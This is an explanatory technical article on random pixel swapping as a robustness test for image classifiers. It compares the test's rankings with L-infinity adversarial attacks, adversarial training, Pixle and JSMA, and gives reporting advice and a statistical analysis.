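# Random pixel swapping as a robustness test for image classifiers, and how its rankings compare with L-infinity attacks

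## What the test measures and the ideas behind it

Random pixel swapping tests how well an image classifier copes with damaged input. Suppose the input is a photograph of a frog from CIFAR-10, a standard benchmark of small colour pictures in ten categories. The picture has 32 × 32 = 1,024 pixels, each with a red, a green and a blue value, which makes 3,072 numbers, or features. A tester picks a quarter of these at random, 768 numbers, and shuffles them among their original positions, which covers the picture in coloured speckle. The tester then checks whether each of two classifiers still labels it a frog. Repeating this over thousands of test pictures, with smaller and larger shares of the values shuffled, produces a curve for each classifier that shows its accuracy at each level of damage.

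In 2018, Galloway, Tanay and Taylor ran the pixel-swapping test on two networks. One was a small four-layer network trained with weight decay, which penalizes large parameters. The other was much larger and had been trained to withstand L-infinity disturbances, which can change every feature but only slightly. Which network did better depended on the kind and amount of disturbance.

### Labels, and how to make them wrong

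A classifier receives a picture as a list of numbers. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, scale each feature to lie between 0 and 1 and write the network as $F(x) = \text{softmax}(Z(x))$, where $Z(x)$ is a list of raw scores, called logits, one for each class. The softmax function turns these scores into positive numbers that add up to 1, which people usually read as probabilities, and the label is the class with the largest number. Accuracy depends only on whether the label is correct. A network might give "frog" 0.97 on the clean picture and only 0.31 on the speckled one, and its accuracy would stay the same as long as every other class stayed below 0.31. With ten equally common classes, random guessing gives an average accuracy of 10%.

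*Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) introduced the term "adversarial examples" for images with an imperceptible, non-random perturbation that changes a network's prediction. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) uses the term in nearly the same way, for a natural-looking input made by applying a small, well-crafted change to a real one in order to cause a wrong output. The speckled frog does not fit this description, because its speckle is random rather than crafted and is easy to see once a quarter of the values have moved.

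### Average case and worst case

Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, put the difference between accidental and deliberate damage into two formulas. The first defines corruption robustness:

$$\mathbb{E}_{c \sim C}\left[\mathbb{P}_{(x,y) \sim \mathcal{D}}\left(f(c(x)) = y\right)\right]$$

In words: draw a corruption $c$ from some set $C$, apply it to pictures $x$ with true labels $y$, and record how often the classifier $f$ is still right, on average. Adversarial robustness replaces the average over corruptions with a minimum:

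$$\min_{\|\delta\|_p < b}\ \mathbb{P}_{(x,y) \sim \mathcal{D}}\left(f(x+\delta) = y\right)$$

This is the accuracy under the most harmful perturbation $\delta$ within a budget $b$. Taken literally, the formula uses a single $\delta$ for all pictures. Attackers normally tailor the perturbation to each picture, so *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) defines the worst case by taking the largest loss that an allowed change to each picture can cause and averaging it over pictures.

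Pixel swapping is a test of the first kind. The set $C$ contains the possible ways of scrambling a given share of the features, and the tester picks from it at random. The most similar corruption in Hendrycks and Dietterich's benchmark is impulse noise, a colour version of salt-and-pepper noise that bit errors can cause.

According to Carlini and colleagues, a few hundred or a few thousand random draws are often enough to estimate an average. Sampling doesn't work for a worst case. They give the example of a system that fails one time in a billion, where a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of catching even one failure. Finding the worst case requires a search, which is usually too large to finish. A failed attack therefore does not prove that no harmful perturbation exists, and accuracy under attack is only an upper bound on the true worst-case accuracy. Accuracy under random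 swaps is also an upper bound, usually a very loose one, on worst-case accuracy for scrambles of the same share of features, because the worst scramble does at least as much harm as the average one.

A linear classifier shows how much more an attack can change a score than random noise of the same size. Suppose the score for "frog" is a weighted sum of the 3,072 features, the weights all have the same size $a$ but differ in sign, and each feature can move up or down by $\varepsilon$. An attacker who knows the weights moves every feature in the direction that lowers the score, which drops by $3{,}072\,a\varepsilon$. If a coin toss decides each direction instead, the changes mostly cancel, and the score typically changes by $\sqrt{3{,}072}\,a\varepsilon$, or about $55\,a\varepsilon$. The attacker's effect is therefore about 55 times as large, even though every feature changes by the same amount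 in both cases.

Deep networks are not linear, but they also show a gap between robustness to random noise and robustness to attack. *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?* (2019) cites earlier proofs that a network can be robust to random noise and remain vulnerable to attack. In *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (2019), heavy artificial snow placed at random exposed fewer weaknesses than lighter snow adjusted by an optimiser. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) calls training on zero-mean random noise very inefficient at preventing adversarial examples.

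### Three ways to measure a change

Papers mostly use three units to measure a perturbation budget, which is the limit on how much an image may be changed. As an example, we can damage a toy image with four features, (0.2, 0.5, 0.5, 0.8), in two ways.

| Change | Result | L0 | L2 | L-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange the first and last values | (0.8, 0.5, 0.5, 0.2) | 2 | 0.85 | 0.6 |
| Add 0.03 to every value | (0.23, 0.53, 0.53, 0.83) | 4 | 0.06 | 0.03 |

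L0 distance counts the features that differ, however large each difference is. L2 distance is ordinary straight-line distance, the square root of the summed squares, so the exchange gives $\sqrt{0.6^2 + 0.6^2} \approx 0.85$. L-infinity distance is the largest change to any single feature. The exchange is the smaller change by L0 and much the larger by the other two, and no conversion rate between the columns will repair that. (Exchanging the two middle values would change nothing at all, since they are equal. The share of features a tester selects for swapping and the share that ends up different are not quite the same number.)

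L0 is counted in two ways. Carlini and Wagner count whole pixels, and treat a pixel as changed if any of its three colour values has changed. The software toolbox *Foolbox* (2017) counts single coordinates, which for a colour picture means features. If all 768 selected values in the frog picture change, L0 is 768 by the *Foolbox* count, but could be anywhere from 256 to 768 by Carlini and Wagner's. An L0 figure therefore means little unless its author says which count was used.

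None of these distances matches human perception well, and Carlini and Wagner decline to say which is best, but each has a rationale. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* ties the L-infinity limit to the precision of the features, since a model might reasonably ignore changes smaller than that precision. L0 suits faults that leave most of the picture intact but make a few values badly wrong. One example Galloway, Tanay and Taylor had in mind was dead pixels in a robot's camera.

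### What the attacker knows

The distance limit restricts how an attacker may change the picture. Carlini and colleagues include it in a threat model, a description of the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) still uses the same scheme. The two standard levels of knowledge are white-box and black-box access. A white-box attacker has the whole model, including its parameters, and can compute how the loss changes with each feature. A black-box attacker has at most the model's outputs, which may be full probabilities or only the winning label. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, adds a range of grey-box cases between them, such as an attacker who knows the architecture but not the parameters.

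Random pixel swapping is an extreme form of black-box testing. The tester needs neither the model's parameters nor its gradients, and queries the model only to score the altered image.

Carlini and colleagues point out that robustness to white-box attackers implies robustness to black-box attackers, but not the reverse. This holds only if both attackers may make the same changes. A network could withstand every white-box attack that changes each feature by at most 8 of the 255 brightness levels and still be fooled by an attacker who knows nothing about the network but changes a few features by 150.

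### Training against an L-infinity attack

Eight levels out of 255, about 0.031 on the 0-to-1 scale, is the usual L-infinity bound for CIFAR-10. (The exchange in the toy example moved two values by 0.6, or 153 levels, some nineteen times as far.) Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, trained their CIFAR-10 defence at this bound. They wrote the task as one optimisation problem nested inside another. For $n$ training pictures $x_i$ with labels $y_i$, it comes to:

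$$\min_\theta\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \max_{\delta_i \in \mathcal{S}} L(\theta, x_i+\delta_i, y_i)$$

Here $\theta$ is the network's parameters and $L$ is the loss, which is high when the network gives the true label a low probability. The set $\mathcal{S}$ contains the allowed perturbations, in this case every $\delta$ that changes no feature by more than the bound.

The inner maximum is an attack. For each training picture, an iterative white-box method called projected gradient descent (PGD) looks for the allowed perturbation that raises the loss most. The outer minimum is ordinary training on the perturbed pictures, which keep their correct labels. The training algorithm adjusts the network's parameters to lower the loss on these pictures, and the attack then runs again on the updated network. Mądry and colleagues use Danskin's theorem to argue that training on one attacked picture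 at a time reduces the worst-case loss. Under the theorem, the gradient at the inner maximum is also a valid direction for the outer problem. They acknowledge that their networks do not meet the theorem's conditions exactly, and rely instead on the observation that the loss on attacked pictures fell consistently during training.

NIST lists this procedure, called adversarial training, among the few defences that have held up against strong attacks, but notes that it takes a lot of computation and usually lowers accuracy on clean pictures. The two classifiers' curves may therefore start at different accuracies before any pixels are swapped, which matters when comparing them.

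If the loss is small for every perturbation in $\mathcal{S}$, no attack in $\mathcal{S}$ can succeed, but this guarantees nothing about perturbations outside it. Mądry and colleagues chose the set to represent images that look alike to a person, and they called more comprehensive notions of similarity an important direction for research.

### Why go outside the bound

Galloway, Tanay and Taylor saw a problem in how the field scored defences. They thought that adversarial training tends to fit a network to one metric at one magnitude, and that a benchmark using the same L-infinity bound rewards this fit. A high score could mean that the network recognises objects more robustly, but it could also mean that a large network has used much of its capacity to fit one particular kind of noise.

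Their argument for this uses the simplest case, a linear classifier with two classes. Let $d(x)$ be the signed distance of a picture from the boundary between the classes, and $y$ its label, $+1$ or $-1$, so that $y\,d(x)$ is positive when the classifier is right. Ordinary training applies the loss to $\|w\|\,y\,d(x)$, where $\|w\|$ is the length of the weight vector. Adversarial training with an L2 limit of $\varepsilon$ applies it to $\|w\|\,(y\,d(x) - \varepsilon)$. This moves every training picture a fixed distance $\varepsilon$ towards the wrong side before the loss is computed, and the person running the training has to choose both $\varepsilon$ and the metric in advance. If $\varepsilon$ is too large, even correctly classified pictures land on the wrong side and training becomes unstable. Weight decay instead shrinks $\|w\|$, which softens the loss around the boundary so that pictures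 already on the right side keep influencing the solution, and it involves no perturbation size.

Extending this argument to deep networks relies on approximation and analogy. The algebra does not show that a WideResNet trained at 8/255 must do badly on scrambled pixels, or that a small network with weight decay must do well. Testing this required a perturbation that neither network had been trained on, and random pixel swapping takes little compute. Galloway, Tanay and Taylor also wanted to test the whole range of perturbation sizes, because a score at a single size could favor a model tuned for that size.

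A fair objection to this test is that an attack on a defence should stay within the threat model the defence states, as Carlini and colleagues hold. They consider breaking a defence from outside its threat model useful research, but not a refutation, because the defenders never claimed to resist that kind of change. On this view, the speckled frog can count against the looser claim that a network is "robust", but not against the claim that it resists L-infinity changes of 8/255. For defences proposed as general, they recommend trying rotations, common corruptions and increasing amounts of random noise.

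It is hard to tell what a ranking from random pixel swapping shows that an L-infinity ranking doesn't, and vice versa, because the two tests differ in several ways at once. Random pixel swapping makes large changes to some features without any knowledge of the model, and averages the outcome. An L-infinity attack makes small changes to potentially all features, using full knowledge of the model, and looks for the worst outcome. When two classifiers change places between the two rankings, any of these differences could be the reason.

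## Choosing which values to change and what to put in their place

In the frog example, the tester shuffled 768 of the picture's 3,072 features among their own positions. The tester could have altered a quarter of the picture in other ways and still called it random pixel swapping, such as by moving whole pixels, which keeps each red, green and blue triple together, or by replacing the selected values with new ones. The last method is pixel replacement rather than swapping, but published descriptions do not always distinguish the two. Two tests that both alter "26%" of a picture can therefore do quite different amounts of damage.

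For one picture `x`, stored as a list of `n` entries scaled between 0 and 1, the main options look like this:

```
k = round(s * n)          # s is the swap fraction
P = k positions drawn at random from the n, without repetition
y = copy of x

# then one of these three:
y[P] = x[P] in a random order            # swapping
y[P] = k new random numbers from 0 to 1  # uniform replacement
y[P] = k coin tosses, each 0 or 1        # extreme replacement
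```

If the unit is a single feature, `n` is 3,072 for CIFAR-10. If it is a whole pixel, `n` is 1,024 and every entry holds three values that move together. Extreme replacement with one coin toss per pixel gives salt-and-pepper noise, a scatter of black and white dots. With a toss for each feature the dots come out coloured. (Putting values in a random order leaves one of them where it was, on average, however large `k` is. With hundreds of values this makes no practical difference.)

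### Pixels or single features

Swapping whole pixels only rearranges colours that the picture already contains, so the frog's greens and browns appear in the wrong places. Swapping single features also creates new colours. A green pixel that receives a high red value turns yellow, even if the picture contained no yellow.

The choice of unit also changes how widely the damage spreads. At a swap fraction of 26%, the whole-pixel version selects 266 pixels, or 798 features. The feature version selects almost the same number of features, 799, but scatters them across more pixels. If it selects features independently, the probability that none of a pixel's three features is selected is $(1-0.26)^3 \approx 0.41$, so about 59% of pixels have at least one selected feature.

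The same calculation is useful for two other swap fractions where the ranking changed in *Adversarial Training Versus Weight Decay* (Galloway, Tanay and Taylor, 2018). CNN-L2, a small network with weight decay, overtook the undefended WRN-Nat at about 5% and the PGD-trained WRN at about 11%.

| Swap fraction | Features selected | Pixels touched if the unit is a feature | Pixels touched if the unit is a pixel |
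|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 154 | 146 (14%) | 51 (5%) |
| 11% | 338 | 302 (30%) | 113 (11%) |
| 26% | 799 | 609 (59%) | 266 (26%) |

The first layer of CNN-L2 processes the image in windows of 8 × 8 pixels. At a swap fraction of 5%, about ten features per window are selected in either version, but they are spread over about nine pixels in the feature version and about three in the pixel version. Accuracy therefore need not be the same in both.

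### What the 2018 description leaves open

Galloway and colleagues describe their procedure briefly: "we randomly swap pixels, and R,G,B are considered separately". They give the crossover points as shares of "features", but the captions of their plots and sample pictures refer to "pixels". In *Adversarial examples are not mysterious, generalization is*, the slides for a talk on the same work, Galloway labels the horizontal axis "fraction of pixels swapped".

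The limit in the swapping test more likely refers to features than to whole pixels, because treating the three channels separately would make little sense if it referred to pixels. Galloway and colleagues also use "pixels" and "features" interchangeably elsewhere. For a search-based L0 attack that they ran alongside the swaps, they describe the limit as a ratio of total pixels, as in the swapping test, but tabulate it as a percentage of features.

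"Separately" could still mean two things. A red value might trade places only with another red value, or with any of the other 3,071 features. Suppose every pixel in a picture of clear sky has red 0.3, green 0.5 and blue 0.9. Swapping within channels leaves the picture unchanged at any swap fraction, while swapping across channels covers it in coloured specks. Most photographs are less uniform, so both methods alter them, but strongly coloured ones will change more when values can cross channels.

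The description also leaves unclear how the pairs were drawn and whether the percentage counts swaps or altered positions. Galloway and colleagues released source code with the paper, so anyone trying to reproduce their curves can check the code for the procedure before guessing.

### One swap alters two positions

If "26% swapped" means 799 swaps, and each swap uses a separate pair of positions, the swaps alter up to 1,598 features, or 52% of the image. If the program instead draws a fresh random pair each time, some positions come up more than once, and the swaps touch about 1,246 different features, or 41%. The pseudocode above selects 799 positions and rearranges the values among them, so it would touch only those 799 features.

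In the 2018 test, the fraction must count either positions or swaps whose pairs can overlap. If each feature could be swapped only once, 3,072 features would allow at most 1,536 swaps and the fraction could not exceed 50%, but Galloway and colleagues discuss ratios up to 0.9. The difference affects how to read the crossover at 11%. If the number of swaps was 11% of the number of features, and pairs could overlap, the swaps had touched about 20% of the features by then.

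Replacement alters one position at a time, but repeated draws can distort its count too. A program that draws 799 positions and allows repeats will hit only about 704 different features. The shortfall grows along the curve. At a nominal 100%, the program makes 3,072 draws and still misses more than a third of the picture, because the draws reach only about 63% of the features. The right-hand end of the accuracy curve then shows a partly intact picture where a reader would expect pure noise. Drawing without repetition avoids this. (Statisticians call this sampling "without replacement", an unlucky name in a test where replacement already means something else.)

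The positions also need a fresh draw for each test picture, so that a network trained on intact pictures meets a different scramble each time. Ivan (2019) studied a different question in *Convolutional Neural Networks on Randomized Data*, applying one fixed rearrangement of the pixels to every training and test picture, so the network could learn the scrambled layout during training.

### How far each value moves

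To see what an L0 count hides, take one selected feature with value $x$ and work out the average squared change under each option.

Uniform replacement writes a random number $U$ between 0 and 1, which has mean ½ and variance 1/12. The expected squared change is the squared distance from $x$ to the mean of the new value, plus the variance of the new value:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[(x-U)^2\right] = \left(x-\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^2 + \tfrac{1}{12}$$

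A coin toss between 0 and 1 also has mean ½, but its variance is ¼, so extreme replacement gives:

$$\left(x-\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^2 + \tfrac{1}{4}$$

Under swapping, the new value comes from the picture itself. If the picture's values have mean $\mu$ and variance $\text{Var}(x)$, the expected squared change for this feature is $(x-\mu)^2 + \text{Var}(x)$. The first term averages to $\text{Var}(x)$ over all the features, so the average for a swap is:

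$$2\,\text{Var}(x)$$

The formula treats the incoming value as an independent draw from the picture, which is a close enough approximation when hundreds of values are swapped. If swaps stay within a colour channel, each channel needs its own variance. For the clear sky, every channel has zero variance, so the expected squared change is zero. Pooling the three channels would instead give a variance of about 0.062 and an expected squared change of about 0.12.

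Averaging the two replacement formulas over the picture as well makes all three comparable. Uniform replacement comes to $\text{Var}(x) + (\mu-\frac{1}{2})^2 + \frac{1}{12}$, and extreme replacement to the same expression with ¼ at the end. For three made-up pictures, each with a mean of 0.5, the average squared change per selected feature is:

| Picture | Swap | Uniform value | Extreme value |
|---|---|---|---|
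| Low contrast, standard deviation 0.1 | 0.020 | 0.093 | 0.260 |
| Moderate contrast, standard deviation 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.146 | 0.313 |
| Half black, half white | 0.500 | 0.333 | 0.500 |

In the low-contrast picture, an extreme value produces thirteen times as much squared change as a swap. If a tester alters 799 features, the L2 distance from the original is about 4.0 with swaps and 14.4 with extreme values, although the L0 distance is about 799 in both cases. About 61 extreme values would produce as much squared change as all 799 swaps. At moderate contrast, the gap between extreme values and swaps is much narrower, and swaps and uniform values change the picture by nearly the same amount.

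Swapping therefore changes a low-contrast picture, such as a foggy landscape, less than a high-contrast one, such as a zebra. Replacement changes even a plain grey picture, by an average squared amount of at least 1/12 per selected feature with uniform values and ¼ with extremes. Swaps cause a larger average squared change than uniform values only when the variance of the picture exceeds $(\mu-\frac{1}{2})^2 + \frac{1}{12}$, which at a mean of 0.5 requires a standard deviation above about 0.29. They never cause a larger average change than extremes, because values between 0 and 1 have a variance of at most ¼, which only a half-black, half-white picture reaches.

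The same swap fraction can therefore damage some pictures in a test set more than others. Comparing two classifiers at that fraction is still fair if both see the same altered pictures. Comparing the fraction with one from a replacement test or another dataset is much riskier. Reporting the average L2 distance alongside the L0 distance at least lets readers see the mismatch.

### Why swaps often do nothing on MNIST

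MNIST is a dataset of handwritten digits in white on a black background. Each image has 28 × 28 = 784 pixels, each with a single brightness value. Most pixels are black, with a value of exactly zero, and swapping two of them leaves the image unchanged.

In a simplified digit with 80% black pixels and 20% white ones, two randomly chosen positions differ in value with a probability of 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32. A swap fraction of 26% selects 204 pixels, but only about 65 of them change, or roughly 8% of the image. Reporting an L0 distance of 204 would overstate the change threefold. Real digits have some grey pixels along the edges of the strokes, which slightly raises the share of swaps that change pixel values.

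Each swap that has an effect changes one pixel from 1 to 0 and another from 0 to 1, which removes a white pixel from the stroke and puts a white speck on the background. Because these changes are so large, the average squared change per selected pixel is still 0.32, close to the 0.33 that uniform replacement gives on this image. Swapping concentrates that change in about a third of the selected pixels, while uniform replacement spreads it over nearly all of them.

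Replacing pixel values gives more control over how many pixels change. Choosing black or white by coin toss would change about half of the 204 selected pixels, while setting them all to white would change about 163. Galloway and colleagues also set pixels to white (a value of 1) in their L0 test on MNIST, which used simple linear classifiers that told threes from sevens. They chose the positions where an adversarially trained classifier had its largest and smallest weights. Setting about 20 such pixels to white reduced the accuracy of a classifier of this kind to chance.

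That experiment and the CIFAR-10 swaps both measure changes with an L0 count, but little else is the same. The experiment overwrites values instead of exchanging them, and it uses a model's weights to choose positions. Twenty pixels on one curve and 26% on the other are therefore not comparable, even after converting both to percentages.

### Pixle, which rearranges pixels but searches

*Pixle* (Ponponi, Scardapane and Uncini, 2022) describes an attack that also alters an image using only its own pixels. Unlike a random swapping test, it searches for rearrangements that fool the classifier. The attack is black-box, needing only the probability that the model gives to the true class.

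Pixle copies the pixels in a small, randomly chosen patch to other positions, which are also random in the standard version, and queries the model with the altered picture. If the probability of the true class is the lowest so far, the altered picture becomes the new candidate; otherwise the attack discards it. After up to 50 such trials, Pixle starts another round from the best candidate. In the main experiments it could run up to 100 rounds, and it stopped as soon as the model gave a wrong label.

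Copying a pixel changes only the destination, so each copy adds at most one pixel to the L0 distance, while a swap can add two. Ponponi and colleagues recommend copying when the altered picture should stay close to the original, and mention swapping as a way to speed up the search when distance matters less. In a random test, both methods give the same expected squared change per altered feature, $2\,\text{Var}(x)$, because the new values come from the same picture. Unlike swapping, copying duplicates some values and erases others, so it can change the distribution of values in the picture.

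Pixle attacked 1,000 CIFAR-10 pictures that a small residual network had classified correctly. (The paper's text calls the network ResNet20, but its tables call it ResNet18.) When Pixle moved one pixel at a time, it fooled the network on every picture, changing an average of 6.9 of the 1,024 pixels and using an average of 314 queries. With a patch setting of 3, it averaged 119 queries but changed 26.8 pixels. In one ImageNet example, copying a single pixel changed the classification from indigo bunting to vase.

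Random swaps need to touch far more of a picture than Pixle does. WRN-Nat, also an undefended residual network, still labelled 15.4% of its test pictures correctly after Galloway and colleagues had swapped 26% of the features, touching perhaps 609 pixels in each picture. The comparison is rough, because the networks differ and Pixle's figures leave out pictures that the network already got wrong, but the difference in pixels touched is about two orders of magnitude. Both methods make the same kind of random move, but Pixle tries more than 40 moves for every pixel it ends up changing and discards those that do too little harm.

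Pixle also shows that a larger squared change does not necessarily have a larger effect on the classifier. The paper tests several rules for choosing the destination of a copied pixel, using a different network, VGG11, on CIFAR-10. One rule favoured destinations whose old value was very different from the new one, which made each change large, and another favoured destinations with a similar value, which made each change small. Each rule kept some randomness and fooled the network on about 99% of pictures. The rule that favoured small changes altered 3.1 pixels on average, and the other altered 5.9. The number of pixels varied widely from picture to picture, so the order of the two rules may not mean much, but there is no sign that larger changes did more harm per pixel. The formulas above describe only the damage to the picture, so a tester still has to measure the effect on accuracy.

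The journal version, *Rearranging Pixels Is a Powerful Black-Box Attack* (Pomponi, Dántoni and colleagues, 2023), adds a white-box variant called Wixle, which uses the model's gradients to choose pixels. It is more likely to copy pixels with large gradients and to overwrite pixels with small ones. For adversarial training, Pomponi and colleagues skip the search. They draw a random percentage of pixels to move, choose the positions using the same gradient-based probabilities, and copy all the pixels in one step.

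Without the search, Wixle comes close to a random pixel test, but the model affects how likely each position is to be chosen. A tester who describes pixels as "randomly chosen" should therefore add that every position was equally likely, if that is true. The tester should also check that neither classifier was trained on images with rearranged pixels, because the damage must be new to both.

### What to report

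Someone repeating the test needs these settings:

- The unit, pixel or feature, and the total number of units in a picture. For feature swaps, also whether values can cross between colour channels.
- The operation: swapping, copying from the same picture, or replacement. For replacement, the exact distribution of the new values, since "random noise" could mean either of the two rows of arithmetic above.
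- How the positions were drawn: with equal odds or not, with or without repetition, and afresh for each picture or once for all of them.
- What the percentage counts. This could be swaps, selected positions or positions that ended up different, and on MNIST the last two are far apart.
- The measured L0 and L2 distances, averaged over the test pictures at each swap fraction.
- The point at which the damage happens. Many programs rescale a picture before the network receives it, and 0 and 1 may no longer mean black and white after that step.

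Swapping pixels is less sensitive than replacing them to whether the program rescales the picture before or after the change. If the program rescales each picture by the mean and standard deviation of all its features, swapping before or after that step gives the same result, because rearranging the values changes neither number. Replacing values usually changes both, so doing it before rescaling also changes how the program rescales the untouched pixels.

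A sufficient description of the pseudocode at the start might read: "Before any rescaling, we drew 799 of the 3,072 features in each test picture uniformly at random without replacement and shuffled their values, allowing them to move between channels." The measured distances can then go in a table beside the accuracies.

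## What random placement controls for

Galloway and colleagues describe random swapping as a "weak black-box attack that controls for the perturbations' saliency", but they do not define saliency. It could mean that a perturbation looks like something to a viewer, as when an attack adds a faint horse to a photograph of a truck, or that it falls on the features that most affect the model's output. The single copied pixel that made a network label an indigo bunting as a vase was highly salient in the second sense, although a viewer would see only a speck.

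Random swaps produce speckle that doesn't look like a horse or any other object, so saliency to a viewer stays close to zero for every model. Random placement controls saliency to the model less well, because some swaps land on important features by chance and can hurt one model more than another.

### When the perturbation looks like an object

Galloway and colleagues do not equate accuracy under a white-box attack with robustness, because accuracy does not reflect what the perturbation looks like. Their simplest example is a linear classifier they trained to tell threes from sevens. Its weights start out as the average three minus the average seven, so an attack that follows the weights adds a faint three to a seven, or the reverse. They call the resulting pictures ambiguous even to a person. With an L-infinity limit of 0.25, the attack caused 59% errors on this classifier. In *Explaining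 and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, an attack with the same limit caused 99% errors on an earlier classifier, using a perturbation that was hard to recognise. Some of the 59% may be pictures that a person would also get wrong, but they still count as errors.

For CIFAR-10 the evidence is less direct. Galloway and colleagues started from nearly uniform grey noise and took 50 gradient steps towards each class. With their small networks, the noise came to resemble the training pictures, without the fine detail. CNN-L2 classified the finished images with 41–81% confidence. Galloway, Taylor and Moussa had run a similar test in *Predicting Adversarial Examples with High Confidence* (2018), using three WideResNets, two of them PGD-trained. All three networks reached 100% confidence on images that still looked mostly like noise, although the "ship" images from the PGD-trained networks had more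 blue near the corners. Galloway, Taylor and Moussa found these images much less convincing than those from models with strong weight decay or low-precision arithmetic.

If the same holds for attacks on photographs, two networks could have equal accuracy under attack but make errors for different reasons, one because of meaningless texture and the other because of a visible hint of the wrong object. This is plausible, but these experiments don't establish it, because they started from noise rather than photographs, used different step counts for the two groups of networks, and relied on the researchers to judge the images by eye. An attack limited to 8/255 also has much less room to create a recognizable shape.

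### Giving both models the same pictures

Let $\text{acc}(A, \delta)$ be the share of test pictures that model $A$ labels correctly after perturbation $\delta$. A white-box test builds one perturbation for each picture and model, $\delta_A$ for $A$ and $\delta_B$ for $B$, and compares $\text{acc}(A,\delta_A)$ with $\text{acc}(B,\delta_B)$. The difference splits into two parts:

$$\big[\text{acc}(A,\delta_A)-\text{acc}(B,\delta_A)\big]+\big[\text{acc}(B,\delta_A)-\text{acc}(B,\delta_B)\big]$$

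The left bracket compares two models on the same pictures, and the right bracket compares model $B$ with itself on two different sets of pictures. Suppose both models score 50% on their own perturbations, but $B$ scores 80% on the ones built for $A$. The brackets are then −30 and +30 points, so the models tie on the test.

In a random test, the perturbation $\pi$ comes from a distribution that depends on neither model. If each model gets its own draw, the right-hand bracketed term averages to zero. If both get the same draw, the term is exactly zero, and the comparison is $\text{acc}(A,\pi)-\text{acc}(B,\pi)$.

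Using the same draw also makes small differences easier to detect. Here is a made-up result for 1,000 scrambled pictures:

| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **A right** | 550 | 50 |
| **A wrong** | 70 | 330 |

Model $A$ scores 60% and model $B$ scores 62%. If these scores came from two unrelated sets of 1,000 pictures, the standard error of the difference would be about 2.2 points. Because both models saw the same pictures, only the 120 on which they disagree affect the difference, and the standard error falls to $\sqrt{120 - 20^2/1000}\,/\,1000$, or about 1.1 points. Part of this reduction comes from using the same photographs, and part from scrambling them in the same way. A tester can do both by saving the scrambled test set once and running every model on it.

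The white-box comparison is still valid. A real attacker would tailor the perturbation to the model, so someone choosing a model to withstand attackers wants to know how each one performs on the images perturbed to be worst for it. The paired test instead compares how two models cope with the same damage when it is tailored to neither.

Random placement is a control because it chooses the perturbation without reference to either model, but other methods can do this too. Galloway, Taylor and Moussa also added a constant to every pixel, which lightens or darkens the whole image equally for all models. On MNIST, the PGD-trained defence handled this worse than an undefended network did. However, the researchers thought of the test after studying the defence's first layer, where only three of 32 filters had any non-zero weights, and each of those had just one. The layer did little more than scale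 the brightness and apply a threshold. So they gave every model the same perturbation, but had chosen it with one model's weakness in mind.

Random swapping seems less open to this objection because Galloway and colleagues describe it as a held-out test and took no specific steps to prepare their networks for it. But a tester who tried six kinds of random damage and published only the one with the most striking reversal would reintroduce the problem, even if each draw was random.

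### JSMA, which looks for the salient features

Galloway and colleagues ran a second L0 test that selects pixels deliberately instead of at random. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues introduced this attack, now known as the Jacobian-based Saliency Map Attack (JSMA), in *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (2015) as a way to push a picture into a chosen class by changing few features. The Jacobian is the table of derivatives that shows how much each output would change with a small increase in each input feature.

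For a target class $t$, JSMA scores every pair of features $p$ and $q$ using two sums:

$$\alpha=\sum_{i\in\{p,q\}}\frac{\partial Z_t}{\partial x_i}\qquad\qquad \beta=\sum_{i\in\{p,q\}}\ \sum_{j\neq t}\frac{\partial Z_j}{\partial x_i}$$

Here $\alpha$ is the effect of brightening the pair on the target's logit, and $\beta$ is the combined effect on all the other logits. The attack considers only pairs with $\alpha>0$ and $\beta<0$, and picks the one with the largest $-\alpha\beta$. It sets both features to their maximum value, removes them from the search, recalculates the derivatives on the altered image and repeats. It stops when the network outputs the target class or the number of changed features reaches the limit.

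The attack uses pairs because few single features meet both conditions. Papernot and colleagues give an example in which one feature has a target derivative of 5 but raises the other classes by 0.1, and another has a target derivative of −0.5 but lowers the others by 6. Neither feature qualifies alone, but together they give $\alpha=4.5$ and $\beta=-5.9$, for a score of about 26.6. A CIFAR-10 picture has about 4.7 million possible pairs, so each step takes far more computation than a random swap. The search is also greedy, so it takes the best pair at each step and never undoes a choice.

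(The formula uses logits for a reason. Softmax probabilities always add up to 1, so any gain for the target equals the loss for the other classes. With probabilities, $\beta$ would always be $-\alpha$ and would add no information. Carlini and Wagner note that Papernot and colleagues nevertheless used the probabilities when they attacked networks protected by a defence called distillation.)

In the original experiments on MNIST, JSMA reached the chosen class 97% of the time. Its successful attacks changed an average of 4.02% of the pixels, or about 32 of 784. Papernot and colleagues also ran it on a completely black image. For the targets 0, 2, 3 and 5, the pixels it turned white formed a recognisable digit. Pixels chosen for their effect on the model can therefore form a shape that a viewer recognises, which almost never happens with random positions.

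### The 2018 JSMA results

Galloway and colleagues attacked WRN and CNN-L2 with JSMA, targeting each of the nine wrong classes for every picture. The table gives the share of attacks that reached their target class, so a lower figure is better for the network.

| Limit on changed features | Source pictures | WRN | CNN-L2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 | 33% | 20% |
| 2% | 10 | 58% | 52% |
| 3% | 10 | 81% | 69% |
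| 4% | 10 | 86% | 81% |
| 5% | 10 | 89% | 88% |
| 1% | 100 | 28.4% | 26.9% |

CNN-L2 has the lower figure in all six rows, but the evidence is limited. At the 1% limit, 30 of 90 attacks (ten pictures with nine targets each) succeeded against WRN and 18 against CNN-L2. At the 5% limit, the counts were 80 and 79. The first five rows also seem to use the same ten pictures with an increasing limit, so they are not independent.

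With 100 pictures there were 900 attacks, of which 256 succeeded against WRN and 242 against CNN-L2. If every attack were independent, the standard error of the difference would be:

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.284\times0.716}{900}+\frac{0.269\times0.731}{900}}\approx 0.021$$

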